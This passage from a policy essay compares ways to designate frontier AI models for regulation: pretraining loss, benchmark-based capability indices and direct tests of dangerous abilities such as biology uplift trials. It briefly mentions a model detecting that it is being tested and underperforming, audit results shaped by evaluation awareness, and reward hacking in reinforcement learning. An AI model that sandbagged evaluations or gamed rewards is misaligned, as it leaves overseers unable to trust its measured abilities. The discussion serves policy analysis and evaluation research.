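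Some of the acceleration may not be real. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the graph may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that its held-out text is small. Recent models may also do better on OpenAI's code because developers now train them on more code. Ivanov's results in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* are somewhat reassuring. He measured the loss of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, and found that the three losses correlated strongly.

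### What happens after pretraining

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December, in the same post in which he disclosed how little compute many Claude models had needed. He praised OpenAI for publishing its curve and released Anthropic's own. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

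The one that matters most for designation is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures from his charts, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
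| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(The two companies measure loss in different ways, so OpenAI's figures bear no relation to Anthropic's.)

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but their index scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 and o3 are a more damaging case because loss ranks them in the wrong order. A loss threshold of 0.89 would designate GPT-4.5 and leave out o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. The newer Claude models show a milder version of the problem. The index rose by 4.7 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, when loss fell by only 0.002, but by 2.0 points from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, when loss fell by 0.006. An unreleased model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score.

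Defenders of loss have a good answer to this, at least for designation, because undemonstrated ability includes what a model could do with further training. 杨 reports Pachocki's view that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning draw out abilities already latent in the pretrained model. If so, the matching figures for GPT-4o and o1 indicate that a developer could turn a model like the first into a model like the second. An authority would have wanted to know roughly that before o1 existed, and no test of GPT-4o as released could have shown it. GPT-4.5 may likewise have had more unused potential than o3 when Anthropic scored it.

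One problem with classifying by loss is that models with similar loss can end up with very different capabilities. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. An authority using loss would have had to include both models in the class or neither. Including GPT-4 in 2023 because of what developers would make of similar models by late 2025 seems premature, given how little anyone then knew about the methods. Excluding both would have left out GPT-5.2, which is far more capable than GPT-4.

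Ivanov estimated the speed of this hidden improvement using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and the loss of the pretrained model underneath. The equation accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, the score still rises by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improve by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 per cent of the progress would continue if pretraining stopped improving (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the closed models of the leading companies, and he is unsure that it does.

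By the same estimate, a model that narrowly avoids designation under a loss threshold would be about 7 points more capable than one that narrowly avoided it a year earlier. A loss threshold would therefore still go out of date as post-training improves, but unlike a compute threshold, it would not go out of date as pretraining becomes more efficient.

Even for pretraining alone, loss may not be needed to predict ability. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, modelled benchmark scores directly from the training budget. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tasks, and this direct approach extrapolated better than the earlier one, which predicted scores through loss. Developers do not all use the same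 ratio, so an authority could not apply the formula across companies as it stands, but the result weakens the assumption that forecasts of ability should be based on loss.

### Putting two companies on one scale

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had a loss of 0.237. This difference does not mean that Fable predicts text three times as well. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's point that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

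Tokenizers cause part of the difference. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's cuts each word into many more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Take two models that predict the same text equally well and have a loss of 0.25 per character. If the tokens of one model average four characters, its loss per token is

4 × 0.25 = 1.0.

If those of the other average three characters, its loss per token is

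3 × 0.25 = 0.75.

Two models each have a total loss of 3.0 over 12 characters, but one uses three tokens and the other four, so their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. A threshold of 0.80 per token would catch only the model with the shorter tokens, and its maker could avoid the threshold by switching to longer ones. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes fixes this, and Ivanov made an adjustment of this kind in his study. In reply to Davidmanheim's objection, several OpenAI employees said that adjusting was not hard and that the company had not yet made a specific proposal.

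The test text is harder to settle, since some texts are more predictable than others and a developer can lower its loss on any text by training on similar material. Developers would all have to be tested on the same text and be unable to train on it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), who write for the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, think a reasonable third party could put together such a data set fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). An authority would also need access to the version of the model that existed before post-training, which customers don't normally see. It could not confirm the loss without that access, whereas it can confirm a compute figure with the firm that rented out the chips.

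Even with a common data set, the authority would not know what a given loss means. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach zero loss, and Pachocki concedes that nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, or floor. 杨 reports him as saying that the closer a model comes to the floor, the more intelligence a small further fall may represent. The published figures are consistent with a floor for OpenAI's text of 0.60 or 0.30. If the floor were 0.60, a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.68 would halve the avoidable error, from 0.16 to 0.08. If it were 0.30, the same fall would reduce the avoidable error by 17 per cent, from 0.46 to 0.38.

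### Looking worse on purpose

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a company wanting to avoid a designation can raise its measured loss with almost no downside. It can change how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) declines towards the end of pretraining. It can add a second training objective, or replace next-token prediction with a method such as text diffusion, for which cross-entropy is not the natural measure. It can also leave a mismatch between the format of its training data and that of the test. According to Kaplan, such choices can raise the measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. Customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss. By contrast, a company that lowers its score on a capability index must either sell a worse product or lie about it, and an auditor can more easily catch the lie.

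Larsen and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because the formula takes the logarithm of a probability of zero. Loss also rises if the model merely makes the letter very unlikely. If one token in a thousand contains a Z and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of e<sup>−100</sup>, they add 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 to the average loss. That would move a model from 0.70, which is in Pachocki's window, to about 0.80.

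Any competent auditor would notice the missing letter. Larsen and colleagues worry about subtler tricks and suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to reveal what the company has hidden. They also think it would sometimes be impossible to tell whether a company was cheating. For example, a developer might train its model to predict several tokens at once because that works better, and this might also raise the model's loss on the standard test.

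Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game than a pretrained model's loss, although he agrees that a company could easily sabotage its result on a particular data set. Kaplan's argument is stronger for models on sale, where poor scores cost the company money. But a company would be less tempted to sabotage its results under a designation rule than under the limits Pachocki has in mind, because it would be avoiding evaluations and reports rather than a halt to its most important project.

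### A limit and a label

Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies unable to lower their loss under a cap would take smaller, cheaper pretrained models and apply very intensive reinforcement learning, perhaps slipping ordinary next-token prediction into that stage. He considers this the more dangerous route. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to raise its score in ways nobody wanted. Anthropic also gave four models with different pretrained bases the same post-training, and in an automated audit the models with stronger bases showed less misaligned behaviour. On a scale where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67.

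Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being evaluated, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the audit. Kaplan also accepts that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor, though he expects the monitoring models to improve too. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes another of Anthropic's worries, that companies would use the waiting time to find better training methods.

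Larsen and colleagues emphasize that last point. Under a cap, companies would keep discovering improvements they could not use, and the backlog could leak to a rival or produce a sudden jump in capability once somebody lifted or broke the cap. They also find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap. They still favour the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because a delay is valuable and companies could amend the standard later.

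Most of these objections no longer apply if loss only triggers a designation. A company may cross the line whenever it accepts the duties, so it has little reason to stockpile discoveries or distort its training. Other objections become more serious. Pachocki names four difficulties: comparing companies, the gap between loss and any evaluation a developer could act on, progress outside pretraining, and the unknown floor. Larsen and colleagues worry little about the gap between loss and evaluations or about the floor, because those affect when to slow down, and they think the time is now. An authority cannot set those two difficulties aside, because if it designates one model at 0.79 and exempts another at 0.81, it has to explain what the difference means for public safety, which nobody can do at present.

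Regulators could still use pretraining loss as an alert. It is known after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, which is later than a compute figure but earlier than any test of the finished model. An unusually sharp fall in loss would be a sensible reason to ask a company for evaluations, even if the model's training compute were unremarkable. Annex XIII of the AI Act does not list loss among its criteria, but the Commission can add indicators.

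In his proposal for pacing, Kaplan would similarly keep loss as an early warning, and add a capability index, measured after post-training, and internal tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. Developers would also track how much AI speeds up their own research and how far humans remain involved in it. Evaluators with employee-like access, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised, would test unreleased models, and a company might wait some days before using a new model for AI research. These evaluators could also measure the pretrained model's loss on a secret text, so that an authority would not have to rely on the company's own figure.

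## The case for extrapolating from benchmark scores

Kaplan would use a capability index alongside pretraining loss. The index comes from the finished model's scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with known answers). Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so a few tests can place a model on a general scale, and its position indicates what else it can probably do. If every model known to find serious software flaws is above a certain point, an authority could treat a new model above that point as probably able to find them too, even if nobody has tested it for this.

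Extrapolating from benchmark scores avoids some of the problems with using compute or loss. An index of benchmark scores reflects gains from better algorithms and reinforcement learning. Models from different companies can be compared on the same tests even if they use different tokenizers, and developers run many of these benchmarks anyway. But the authority has to wait until the model exists, and the inference depends on how well the scores predict abilities that nobody has tested.

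### How closely scores move together

Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank on a coding benchmark as to its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

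Researchers usually measure this overlap with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation between models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied it to 77 pretrained models from 21 families. The main component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and three components together explained about 97 per cent. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related technique on 156 models and ten benchmarks, and found that one factor explained 75 per cent.

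Other analyses differ on how many factors underlie benchmark scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models, which found a general factor that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Burnell and colleagues found three factors instead of one. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to unmet preconditions, such as the need for a set of tests broad enough to cover the abilities that matter.

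The correlation between benchmarks also depends on which models are compared. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both grow with age. Epoch AI warns of a similar effect in its own data, since models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. An authority needs to compare models of similar strength, near the threshold, where the correlation could be much weaker. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) is encouraging here, because it found that the main component explained 79.4 per cent of the variation in scores among frontier models alone.

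Benchmark scores can correlate strongly for two reasons, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls "deep" and "contingent", and the data look much the same in both cases. In the deep case, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each one.

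The difference matters a great deal for designation. Few customers ask for help with planning a biological attack, so if the contingent view is right, a high general score is weak evidence that a model could provide that help. Epoch AI's analysis offers slight support for this view. It found a general component that captured about half the variance, and a smaller one on which Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. Models that score high on the smaller component are good at long tasks with tools but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and the benefit apparently did not extend to everything else.

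### Observational scaling laws

Ruan and colleagues used the common component to build scaling laws without training any models. An ordinary scaling law describes one family of models, trained by the same recipe at several sizes, and a curve fitted to one family does not carry over to another whose developer gets more from each operation. They dealt with this by putting an intermediate quantity between compute and performance. For a model with training compute *F*, the capability *S* is approximately

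*S* ≈ *θ* × log(*F*) + *ν*

where *θ* and *ν* differ from family to family and express how efficiently each one turns compute into capability. A second equation, an S-shaped curve shared by all families, relates *S* to performance on some harder task.

The researcher calculates *S* from ordinary benchmark scores, fits the curve for the harder task on models already tested on it, and reads off the expected result for an untested model. The researcher doesn't need to know the model's compute, so the method also works for closed models such as GPT-4. Ruan and colleagues report that a curve fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5 precisely predicted how GPT-4 would perform as an agent.

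### The Joint Research Centre's proposal

In October 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre published *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), which sets out a way to turn extrapolation from benchmark scores into a classification rule. The method addresses the definition of high-impact capabilities in point 64 of the AI Act. The paper leaves open whether the method is suitable for deciding which models pose systemic risk.

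The authority first chooses benchmarks, which should be widely accepted, measure general abilities and differ from one another. Running each one should cost less than about $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days. The suggested set contains MMLU-Pro (knowledge questions with ten answer options), GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), the hardest level of MATH, HumanEval (short programming tasks), and parts of two benchmarks that test a model as an agent, SWE-Bench Verified and MLE-Bench.

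Next, the authority puts many models' scores in a table and standardises each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Principal component analysis of the standardised table gives each benchmark a weight. A model's overall score is the weighted sum of its standardised results, and the threshold is the overall score of a reference model that the authority considers borderline.

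A small example with invented scores shows the arithmetic. Four models have taken two tests:

| Model | Chemistry | Programming | Standardised chemistry | Standardised programming | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 12 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.98 |
| B | 58 | 36 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.28 |
| C | 62 | 68 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.13 |
| D | 74 | 44 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.13 |

The average is 60 in chemistry and 40 in programming, and the standard deviations are 10 and 20. With two positively correlated tests, the analysis always gives equal weights, here 0.707 each, so model C scores 0.707 × (0.2 + 1.4) = 1.13. The main component explains 82 per cent of the variance. Suppose the authority takes C as its reference, and a new model E arrives with 80 in chemistry and 30 in programming. Its standardised results are 2.0 and −0.5, and its combined score is

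0.707 × (2.0 − 0.5) = 1.06,

which is below the threshold. Model E is better at chemistry than any of the others and still escapes designation, because weak programming offsets it. That is acceptable if the rule is about general ability, and a missed model if the rule is about chemical weapons.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried their method on 33 models and the first four benchmarks in the basket. With scores expressed as fractions of 1, the result was

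Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25.

The proposal uses GPT-4o as the reference for illustration, which puts the threshold at 0.99. The four benchmarks contributed almost equally once standardised, and the proposal includes a simpler version that averages them. The order of the models was also fairly stable, with about 96 per cent of model pairs keeping their order when one benchmark was left out.

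Small differences matter near the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94 and would have passed with less than two more percentage points on GPQA Diamond. The choice of reference model matters much more, and no statistical method can determine which one to use. With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models reach the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues remark that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference by July 2025. With o1-preview, the early version of o1 in their table, only two models reach the threshold.

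They leave that choice to the authority, on legal, policy and risk grounds. The authority must also decide which benchmarks represent general ability, and which models belong in the table that produces the weights.

### Tests that wear out

A benchmark stops being useful once all the leading models do nearly perfectly on it. Hobbhahn and colleagues would call a benchmark saturated, and phase it out, when the three most capable models come within one percentage point of the maximum score. This rule keeps benchmarks that contain errors for too long. The best model in their table scored 97 per cent on HumanEval, so HumanEval would stay in the basket, although they thought it plausible that it no longer separated the leading models. They would let the authority set a lower ceiling for benchmarks in which some answers are wrong.

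They recommend revising the benchmarks, test instructions, threshold and list of models in the class every six months. The threshold would follow the most advanced models, so in practice it would rise, and models that fell below it would leave the class.

A model could quickly drop out of a class defined by distance from the leader. On Ho and colleagues' scale of ability, the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, and in late 2025 the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another. An authority that set its threshold 0.2 units below the leader would have designated about ten models. Six months later, at that rate, the frontier would be about 0.275 units higher. If the authority then reset the threshold to 0.2 units below the new leader, even the old leader would fall short of it, despite being as capable as before. A wider margin would keep models in the class longer but would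 also admit more of them.

Another weakness of public benchmarks is that developers can train on the answers. A designation rule gives companies little reason to inflate their scores, but they may do so anyway to impress customers. If the reference model's score is inflated, the threshold rises and an honestly tested model of equal ability falls below it. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test set and let the authority keep hidden tests to check for it. They still want most benchmarks in the basket to be public so that companies can assess their own models.

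### Scores that come out too low

A company that wants to avoid designation has an incentive to score badly. It could train the model to fail one of the tests, or run the test carelessly. The proposal's ban on training with the test set covers training to fail as well as training to succeed, and the authority could detect violations through statistical analysis or whistleblowers. The proposal would also specify how to run the question-and-answer tests: the model reasons step by step, sees no worked examples, and takes most of the tests three times. If the authority gets a substantially better result with the methods the company says it used, the authority's result counts.

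Hobbhahn and colleagues, like Kaplan, count on customers to punish low scores. But a company could submit poor results to the regulator while its product performs well. The rule about the authority's own result is a better safeguard, provided the authority tests the version on sale. It is weaker for tests of agents, because results depend on the scaffold and the company can more easily choose a bad one. A model that detects that it is being tested and underperforms without the company's direction is a harder problem, and it affects every kind of test.

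Low scores can also be accidents. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model and one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025, came 31st of the 33 models in the trial because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. DeepSeek-V3, from the same company, came fifth. Some scores may also have been too high. Oddly, Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scored slightly higher on MATH than o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept with many known failures, and say a real implementation would have to be much more rigorous.

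R1's result still shows a risk in one of their proposals for saving money. They suggest not running the full set of tests on weak models, and stopping when a model scores below, for illustration, 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro. R1 scored 49.9 per cent, so the remaining tests, which might have exposed the mistake, would not have been run. They argue that classification needs only the differences between models, not each model's best performance, but this is true only if the standard procedure lowers all models' scores about equally.

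### One scale for easy and hard tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Kaplan used to compare OpenAI's models, produces a single number by a different method. It is based on item-response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Ho and colleagues set out the method with data on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, because people rarely run old tests on new models or new tests on old ones.

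The gaps are tolerable because the benchmarks overlap. If one model has taken tests 1 and 2, and another has taken tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 connect all three. For each model and benchmark, the method assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>).

*C* is the model's ability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the expected score is 50 per cent. The slope *α* determines how sharply the expected score changes around that point. A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the expected scores match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

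Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives values for ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ability of 150, the exponent is −0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = −0.966, and the expected score is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−0.966</sup>) = 1 / 1.381 ≈ 0.72.

The model therefore has about a 72 per cent chance of solving a puzzle drawn at random from the benchmark. A model with an ability of 140 would have a 25 per cent chance. WeirdML is equally difficult but has a slope of only 0.08, so the same two models' chances are closer together, at 59 and 39 per cent. This is a simple form of extrapolation, since the formula gives an expected score even if the model has never taken the test.

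Saturation affects this method less. When a test becomes too easy, harder ones can be added to the same scale, because the overlapping results determine their difficulty. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports seven such additions in July 2026. However, the index requires at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent for each model, so a model that scored above 90 per cent on every existing test would have no index until someone wrote harder ones. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also the least certain, because most models fail them almost completely.

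This continuity would allow a fixed threshold. An authority could set it at 150, the value Epoch AI assigns to GPT-5, and later models would be judged against that level however far the frontier had moved. A fixed threshold would suit a rule about a particular danger better than the moving standard in point 64. It would still not be perfectly stable, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale when new results arrive, and a model's index can change even when its own results have not.

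A value of 150 has no meaning by itself, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes as the drawback of combining so many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tried to give their scale meaning by relating it to time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Ability on their scale accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. An authority could use such a relation to explain its threshold in terms of the work a model can do, at least for the software tasks on which the horizons are based.

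The authority would have to choose the benchmarks here too, though the choice may matter less than one would expect. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) built an index from a different set of benchmarks, and it correlated at 0.95 with Epoch AI's index across 118 model versions. The authority would also have to decide how to treat uncertainty, since Epoch AI publishes a range for each model as well as a central estimate. Designating every model whose range reaches the threshold would produce more false alarms than waiting until the whole range lies above it, but would miss fewer models.

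A single number also hides specialisation. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low index score even if it is very capable in its own field. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude has overperformed in software engineering through most of its generations, while its shortfall in mathematics may be narrowing.

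Cybersecurity is a more serious gap for a regulator. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to build a separate Cyber ECI, because the general index includes almost none. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic said in April 2026 could discover software vulnerabilities on its own, has a Cyber ECI score but no general one. An authority that relied on the general index would have had no figure for it. A Cyber ECI score is more informative about such a model, but an authority that uses it is mostly assessing cybersecurity ability directly rather than extrapolating.

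### Difficulty measured on people

In another study for the Joint Research Centre, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) measure models against people. They address the lower threshold, whether a model is general-purpose at all. They rate individual tasks instead of averaging benchmark scores, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and some are easier to pass by guessing.

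The method uses four abilities from a list of 14: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. A language model rates how much of each ability every task demands, following written rubrics that human reviewers have checked. The recommended collection, ADeLe, contains more than 16,000 rated tasks. To measure a model's reasoning at level 3, the evaluator excludes any task that demands more than level 3 of another ability, since the model might fail it for that reason, and calculates the share of the remaining level 3 reasoning tasks that the model solves.

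A model's level for an ability is the demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model solves 55 per cent of the tasks at demand level 4 and 30 per cent at level 5. A straight line between the two crosses 50 per cent at 4.2, so that is the model's level. The evaluator repeats this for each ability to build a profile. Another program can then use the profile and a new task's ratings to estimate, before the model tries the task, whether it will solve it.

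Burden and colleagues propose calibrating the levels so that about one person in 10<sup>*l*</sup> can solve a task of level *l*. About one person in a thousand could solve a level 3 task, for example. A threshold on that scale would be much easier to explain to the public than an ECI of 150. It would also outlast particular benchmarks, because evaluators could replace outdated tasks with new ones of the same level.

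The upper levels of the scale are hard to calibrate. To confirm that one person in 100,000 can solve a task, researchers would have to test about 100,000 people, so Burden and colleagues suggest extrapolating from easier tasks or recruiting experts. The most advanced models are near this end of the scale, where the human comparison is least reliable. The result also depends on who is tested. A chemistry problem that is too hard for a random sample of adults may be routine for chemistry graduates, so the authority would have to choose which population to use.

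It would also have to choose the abilities, the tools that models may use, the passing level, and a way to combine the scores in a model's profile. An arithmetic average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, while a harmonic average penalises weakness more. The choice of average made little difference for the 15 models in the study, but the choice of passing level made a large one. On the arithmetic average, eight models pass at 3.5 and four at 4.0.

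Burden and colleagues think a threshold of 4.0 agrees well with intuition, and they mention GPT-4o as a model that it captures. In their table of averages, however, GPT-4o scores 3.90, just below the threshold, while a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 passes with 4.13. They leave the final figure to the authority and recommend that it publish its reasons.

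## The case for testing dangerous abilities directly

Compute, pretraining loss and benchmark indices all place a model on a general scale. But the AI Act imposes extra duties because of particular harms, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks, and two models with the same general score may differ in those abilities. Supporters of direct assessment therefore want the authority to test for the harmful abilities themselves. This view is easier to defend for strong models, because general scores are a poor guide to which of them are dangerous. General scores can still rule out weak models. A model that cannot follow a page of school chemistry, for example, cannot guide anyone through making a chemical weapon, and an evaluator can see that without a special test. The strictest version of the view, that only a direct test gives any evidence about a harmful ability,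 therefore goes too far.

The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires several departments to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Models qualify based on what they can do in cyber tests, not on their training compute.

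### From question sets to controlled trials

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how the large developers that belong to this industry body test for dangerous abilities. Their tests differ greatly in cost and realism.

Question sets are the cheapest tests to run. LAB-Bench covers practical problems in biological research, and WMDP covers knowledge related to what someone might need for a biological, chemical or cyber attack. A computer marks the answers, and results are available within days. But answering questions is only a small part of carrying out an attack, and many of the sets are now too easy for strong models. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. When models scored below experts, a company could cite the score as a reason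 not to worry, but it no longer can.

In an agent task, the evaluator gives the model tools and a goal and lets it act. Cyber evaluators use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Similar tests are beginning to appear in biology. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a simulated laboratory in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out as much of an experiment on harmless organisms as it could by itself. These tasks are more realistic than questions because the model has to notice its own mistakes and keep going. But the result depends heavily on which tools the model has, and the Forum warns that capture-the-flag exercises reproduce only limited aspects of real attacks.

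Expert red-teaming costs more because specialists spend days or weeks trying to get dangerous help from the model, changing their approach as they go. They can find things that nobody thought to put in a question set, but their results are hard to compare between companies because they depend on who the experts were and how hard they tried. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) adds that red-teaming can prove that a dangerous ability exists but gives no stable basis for deciding whether a model systematically helps non-experts.

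Researchers can answer that question with a controlled trial. They randomly assign people to work with or without the model, give both groups the same task and compare the results. The difference is called uplift. Uplift is the only one of these measures that subtracts what people could have done with a search engine, but it can take months to measure.

The Forum groups assessments by the reasoning behind them, so the same test may appear in more than one group. A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model removes an obstacle, such as a lack of laboratory skill, that experts think prevents most people from causing a particular harm. In a threat simulation, people or the model work through a large part of the harmful process from beginning to end, with safe substitutes for the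 dangerous parts. A developer will often start with a relative assessment and move on to the more expensive ones only if the result is inconclusive.

Much of this is still extrapolation. A relative assessment may use general knowledge benchmarks or even perplexity, and the Forum says that some developers exempt models below a compute threshold from assessment. Direct assessment begins with the bottleneck tests, which take between a few days and a couple of weeks. Developers often keep a version of the model with fewer safety restrictions for these tests, because a refusal to answer could be mistaken for an inability to answer, and someone with modest resources could later undo the refusal.

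### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much models help novices with sensitive laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests). The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

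The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four people with AI models completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five without (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily produce. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was on a task that 68.8 per cent of that group completed, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that the models of mid-2025 did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex procedures but gave a modest benefit. They had expected completion rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent when planning the trial, and with so few successes it had only about a 36 per cent chance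 of detecting a doubling of the odds.

This is probably the best evidence for direct assessment. An authority that knew only how o3 compared with virologists would have expected models of that generation to help novices greatly. Most of the experts and forecasters the researchers consulted expected this too, and METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk afterwards. Participants in both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which no set of test questions would have revealed.

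Another direct test, published eight days after the laboratory trial, had a contrasting result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models outperformed experts, as well as novices with only the internet, on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. The two results are compatible, since laboratory work requires skills that computer tasks do not. But an authority that had commissioned only one of these studies would have formed a very different impression depending on which one it was.

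The laboratory result is also dated. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group had made the right choice at a planning step done on a computer. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) finished the task, so a lack of practical skill seemed to have held them back. According to the notebooks, however, only 29 people had used an approach that could have worked, which raises the completion rate to 41 per cent. Many of the others had followed wrong advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, and they expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. The trial measured the models of 2025 quite directly, but an authority that applies its result to a model of late 2026 is extrapolating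 again.

### One model and four kinds of weapon

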